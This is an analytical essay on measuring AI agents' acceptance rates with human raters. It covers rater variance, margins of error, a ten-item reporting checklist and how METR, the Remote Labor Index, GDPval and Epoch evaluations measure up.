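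An acceptance rate is an average over deliverables, so it is one of the measures that benefit from more items. Estimating what share of maintainers would accept a particular patch requires many raters for that patch. With ten raters, the estimate for a patch that half of all maintainers would accept has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either side. The 2025 simulations treated ratings of different items as independent. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2026, the number of ratings needed went up, and the best number of raters per item also rose for some measures.

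An evaluator who has run out of tasks can also run the agent again on the same ones. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second run on each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Software can score the extra answers for almost nothing, but a person has to judge every new deliverable. Even so, a new run judged by a different rater is usually better value than a second opinion on the old deliverable, because it averages out random variation in the agent's work as well as in the rater's judgment. Having the same rater judge the same deliverable again reduces the margin of error least, though evaluators need some of these repeats to measure inconsistency and drift.

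Some of the budget should also go on deliverables that several raters judge, or the evaluator will have to guess how much severity varies between raters. At the agreement assumed in the table, two raters who judge the same 20 deliverables give an estimate of their difference in severity that is accurate only to within about 24 points either way. With 100 shared deliverables the margin is about 11 points, which is still larger than the 10-point standard deviation in severity assumed here. A small study can rarely collect that many shared judgments for every pair of raters, so estimates pooled from many evaluations with the same kind of rater would be more useful than an estimate from four maintainers alone.

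## What a report of an acceptance rate should state

Nobody can pool estimates of severity across evaluations unless evaluators publish who judged what. Much of the other information that readers need is also missing from published acceptance rates, although the evaluators usually have it already. A full report would give:

1. The exact question put to the raters, what they had in front of them, and how many attempts the agent made. Different questions can produce very different rates from the same work.
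2. The number of raters, their qualifications, and how the evaluators recruited and paid them. The number limits how precise the rate can be, and the other details tell readers whose standard it reflects.
3. The number of raters per deliverable, whether they conferred, and the rule for combining their votes. A majority vote can turn a 60% average into 100%.
4. Agreement corrected for chance, with the formula and the base rate. Without these, careful raters are hard to tell from raters who reject nearly everything.
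5. The acceptance rate of human work under the same raters, with its own interval. If this is missing, a strict panel can make a good agent look weak.
6. What the raters knew about who made the work, and whether they could guess. This helps readers judge whether opinions about AI affected the verdicts.
7. The results on anchor items, with changes from accept to reject and from reject to accept counted separately. The two counts help readers tell a shift in severity from inconsistency.
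8. A confidence interval that allows for the choice of raters as well as tasks. The usual interval can be much too narrow when a few people give all the verdicts.
9. Every change to the criteria, the instructions or the agents' setup, with its date, and whether raters rejudged the earlier work. Otherwise a new rule can look like a better or worse agent.
10. The individual verdicts, with codes for the rater and the deliverable. Other researchers can then recalculate the agreement and the interval, and see where raters split.

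In METR's data, the gap between the tests and the maintainers depends on which question defines success. The unadjusted gap is 34.9 percentage points if success means that a maintainer would merge the patch, but 23.8 points if it means that the maintainer rated the patch at least 80% of the way there. Dividing by the matching human rates reduces the gaps to about 24 and 18 points. A human baseline therefore removes some of the effect of the wording, but readers still need to know the wording.

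### What STREAM already covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, covers roughly half of this list. It applies to the reports that AI developers publish about their models and provides a three-page template for developers. The standard draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

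If people grade the answers, developers should describe the sample of graders, explain the grading process, and state how much the graders agreed. If a language model grades them, developers should name the model, describe any modifications to it and the grading process, and say whether they compared its grades with grades from people or another automated grader. In both cases, they should explain how they created and checked the grading criteria, report the uncertainty in the results, and say how many times they ran the evaluation.

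The summary checklist includes the level of agreement but doesn't mention chance. The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% agreement would therefore satisfy it, even though raters could have agreed about as often by chance. The checklist also has no items for blinding, individual verdicts or drift in the graders' standards. These omissions matter less when graders compare a short answer with an expert's key than when they decide whether a client would accept an animation.

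Under the standard, which is more demanding here than the list above, developers should say which results would show that a model has a worrying capability and which would show that it doesn't. They should also say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. Evaluators who use acceptance judgments could do the same. For example, they might announce before judging starts that they will call an agent as good as professionals only if the whole interval for its adjusted rate is above 90%. They then couldn't choose a more convenient threshold after seeing the results.

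Other reporting standards cover different parts of an evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites "Audit Cards", a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues for reporting the resources evaluators had and any independent review of their work. It also cites a checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues that includes registering the analysis in advance and giving baseline scores for comparison. Many such standards are modeled on CONSORT, which lists what medical researchers should report about a clinical trial.

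A standard like this improves the reporting but does not improve the evaluation. A panel could supply all ten items and still be wrong about the work because it never opened the 3D files.

### Four evaluations against the list

The table applies the list to METR's maintainer study, the first Remote Labor Index paper, GDPval and Epoch's October 2026 automation report. The Epoch column covers only the summaries by Hong and colleagues and by Mantell and Stewart. Epoch's full report is longer, so an item marked "not in the summaries" may still appear there.

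| | METR | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Merge or request changes, ignoring missing tests | Would a reasonable client accept this, given the professional's version? | Which deliverable is better? No verdict on acceptance | Which rubric items for employees does it meet? |
| Raters | Four maintainers, found by cold email, paid hourly plus a bonus | Trained workers and subject experts; number not given | Experts in the occupation; number not in the main text | Not in the summaries |
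| Raters per deliverable | One | Three, by majority vote | Three | Not in the summaries |
| Agreement | Could not be known, since no two maintainers judged the same patch | 94.4%, not corrected for chance | 71%, not corrected for chance | Not in the summaries |
| Human baseline | 68% of 47 merged patches, without an interval | None; human work is the pass mark | Human work is the opponent | An employee's chart, without a score |
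| Blinding | Source hidden, but maintainers could sometimes guess | Evaluators knew which work was the professional's | Work unlabeled, but style could reveal the model | Not in the summaries |
| Anchor items | None, but METR tested for order effects | None described | None in the main text | Not in the summaries |
| Interval | Allows for patches, not maintainers | Allows for projects, and only for Elo scores | None quoted with the headline result | Not in the summaries |
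| Changes | Removed leftover debugging files after the first few patches | Revised the instructions until agreement reached 85%; changes not listed | None in the main text | Removed a task that AI could usually do |
| Individual verdicts | Four example reviews | None; 10 projects are public | None in the main text; 220 tasks are public | Not in the summaries |

METR reports the most about its judging, including small details such as its handling of debugging files, which it first told maintainers to ignore and later deleted before review. Its main gap is the lack of any measure of agreement. This comes from the study's design, so better reporting could not have filled it.

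METR's test for order effects is a partial substitute for anchor items. The maintainers reviewed patches in waves, and the same problem could appear again in a later wave with a different agent's solution. After controlling for the agent and the problem, METR found that the acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7. METR rightly calls this no evidence of an effect, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, so the test doesn't rule out a large shift in strictness in either direction over several waves.

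Mazeika and colleagues don't give the number of evaluators in their account of the judging for the Remote Labor Index. This is the most useful missing fact, and it would take one line to report. If the evaluators differ in severity as much as the last section assumed for METR's maintainers, after allowing for the lower acceptance rate, the best agent's 15.8% would have a margin of error of about 7 points if five evaluators gave all the verdicts and about 5 points if thirty did. Without the number of evaluators, readers can't tell which margin is closer.

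One judge is enough if the claim is about that person. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier test in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems tasks from his own job. He counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. He also disclosed that the AI worked alone except on one task, where it received two rounds of comments. Another researcher might have accepted more of the results, but that wouldn't make Ho's conclusion about his own job wrong.

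### A headline number in full

The headline finding of METR's study is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests, even after adjustment for noise in their decisions. A fuller statement would be:

> Five AI models from 2024 and 2025 each made one attempt at 95 old problems from three software projects. Four maintainers, who were not told who wrote the code, would have merged about 40% of the 265 patches that passed the tests (95% interval roughly 29% to 51%, if maintainers' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points). They would have merged 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had once accepted (interval 54% to 80%), so they accepted the AI patches a little under 60% as often. Only one maintainer judged each patch, so the study doesn't show how often a second maintainer would have agreed.

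The longer version also clears up an ambiguity in "roughly half". The maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or about 42% after adjustment for the human baseline. The 60% is more useful for deciding whether to let an agent work without review, because the maintainers would have sent those patches back. To compare the agents' work with merged human work, the 42% is better.

The interval for the 40% is approximate and probably too narrow, because it treats the 265 patches as independent when many are different models' solutions to the same problem.

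### Objections to reporting this much

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's first review of a GDPval deliverable takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86 at median wages. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000. The actual cost could be lower because experts get faster on tasks they have already seen, or higher because experienced professionals earn more than the median.

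Most of the list requires no extra judging, because the evaluators already know what they asked, whom they hired and what they changed. The main added costs are the human baseline, the anchor items and any extra overlap between raters, and these can be small. For example, having GDPval's experts repeat 50 comparisons as anchor items would add about $4,300, or 2.5% of the total.

**Evaluators can't tell from a small panel how much raters vary.** But leaving raters out of the interval amounts to assuming that they don't, so evaluators can instead report margins for several amounts of variation. In the last section's example with four raters, the margin was 13.7 points when rater severity had a standard deviation of 10 points. It would be 10.7 with a standard deviation of 5, and 17.5 with one of 15. The exact standard deviation matters little if the conclusion holds at the widest margin, but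 readers should know if it holds only at the narrowest.

Readers want one number, and evaluators can put just one in the headline, provided the rest are easy to find. If there is room for a second, it should usually be the human baseline, which adds only a few words, as in "Maintainers accepted 40% of the agents' passing patches and 68% of the human ones."

**Verdicts can be published without exposing raters or leaking the test.** A useful file of verdicts needs only a code for each rater, a code for each deliverable, the agent's name, the date and the verdict. It doesn't need the brief or the rater's comments, so the Remote Labor Index could publish such a file and still keep its 230 test projects private. Knowing that an agent failed a particular project doesn't help a developer who has never seen it.

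The risk to raters is harder to remove when the panel is small. METR had one maintainer from pytest and one from Sphinx, so a column naming the project would link each verdict on those projects to one person, whom other contributors might identify. Evaluators could leave out that column, but then nobody could check whether the projects differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses a similar problem, information that is too dangerous to publish, by having the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. An outside statistician could similarly receive the full file, recalculate the agreement and the intervals, and confirm the published figures.

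### What to keep when money is short

An evaluator who can't afford extra verdicts should still report the question, the panel, the voting rule, the blinding and any changes, and release the verdicts if possible. If there is money for more, the next purchase depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure an agent's absolute capability or to rank several agents.

For an absolute claim, such as "this agent can do a third of the work", the first priority should be a human baseline, which took only 47 of METR's 343 reviews. The second should be spreading the verdicts among more raters, because that narrows the interval without requiring more judging.

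After that, having a second rater judge some of the deliverables would show how repeatable the verdicts are. If most work fails, a random sample will contain very few acceptances, so it is better for the second rater to judge everything the first accepted, plus a random sample of what the first rejected. The evaluators can then weight that sample to represent all the rejections. For an agent with 38 acceptances in 240 projects, checking those and 38 rejections would take about 14 hours at the Remote Labor Index's average of 11.4 minutes per verdict. Anchor items can wait unless the judging lasts for months or the evaluators want to compare the results with an earlier round.

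A report that only ranks agents can state less. If the same raters judge all the agents on the same tasks, in random order, their strictness affects every agent about equally, so the human baseline is optional.

Blinding is still important for rankings, because a rater who dislikes one company's models lowers only those models' scores. A record of how each agent ran is also important. For its July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in the strongest available harness for its family, with minor modifications. This is close to how people use the models, but the results therefore rank combinations of model and harness.

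An absolute claim also depends on which tasks the evaluators left out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Including them would probably have raised every agent's acceptance rate, perhaps without changing the agents' ranking. They also excluded work that requires talking to the client, and including it might have lowered the rates. So even if every verdict were correct, 15.8% would not be the share of all freelance work that an agent can do.

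The amount of detail in the instructions matters for the same reason. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employers who normally give brief instructions should expect an agent to do worse than its published score if the test used detailed ones. They need to see an example of the test's instructions to know whether it did.
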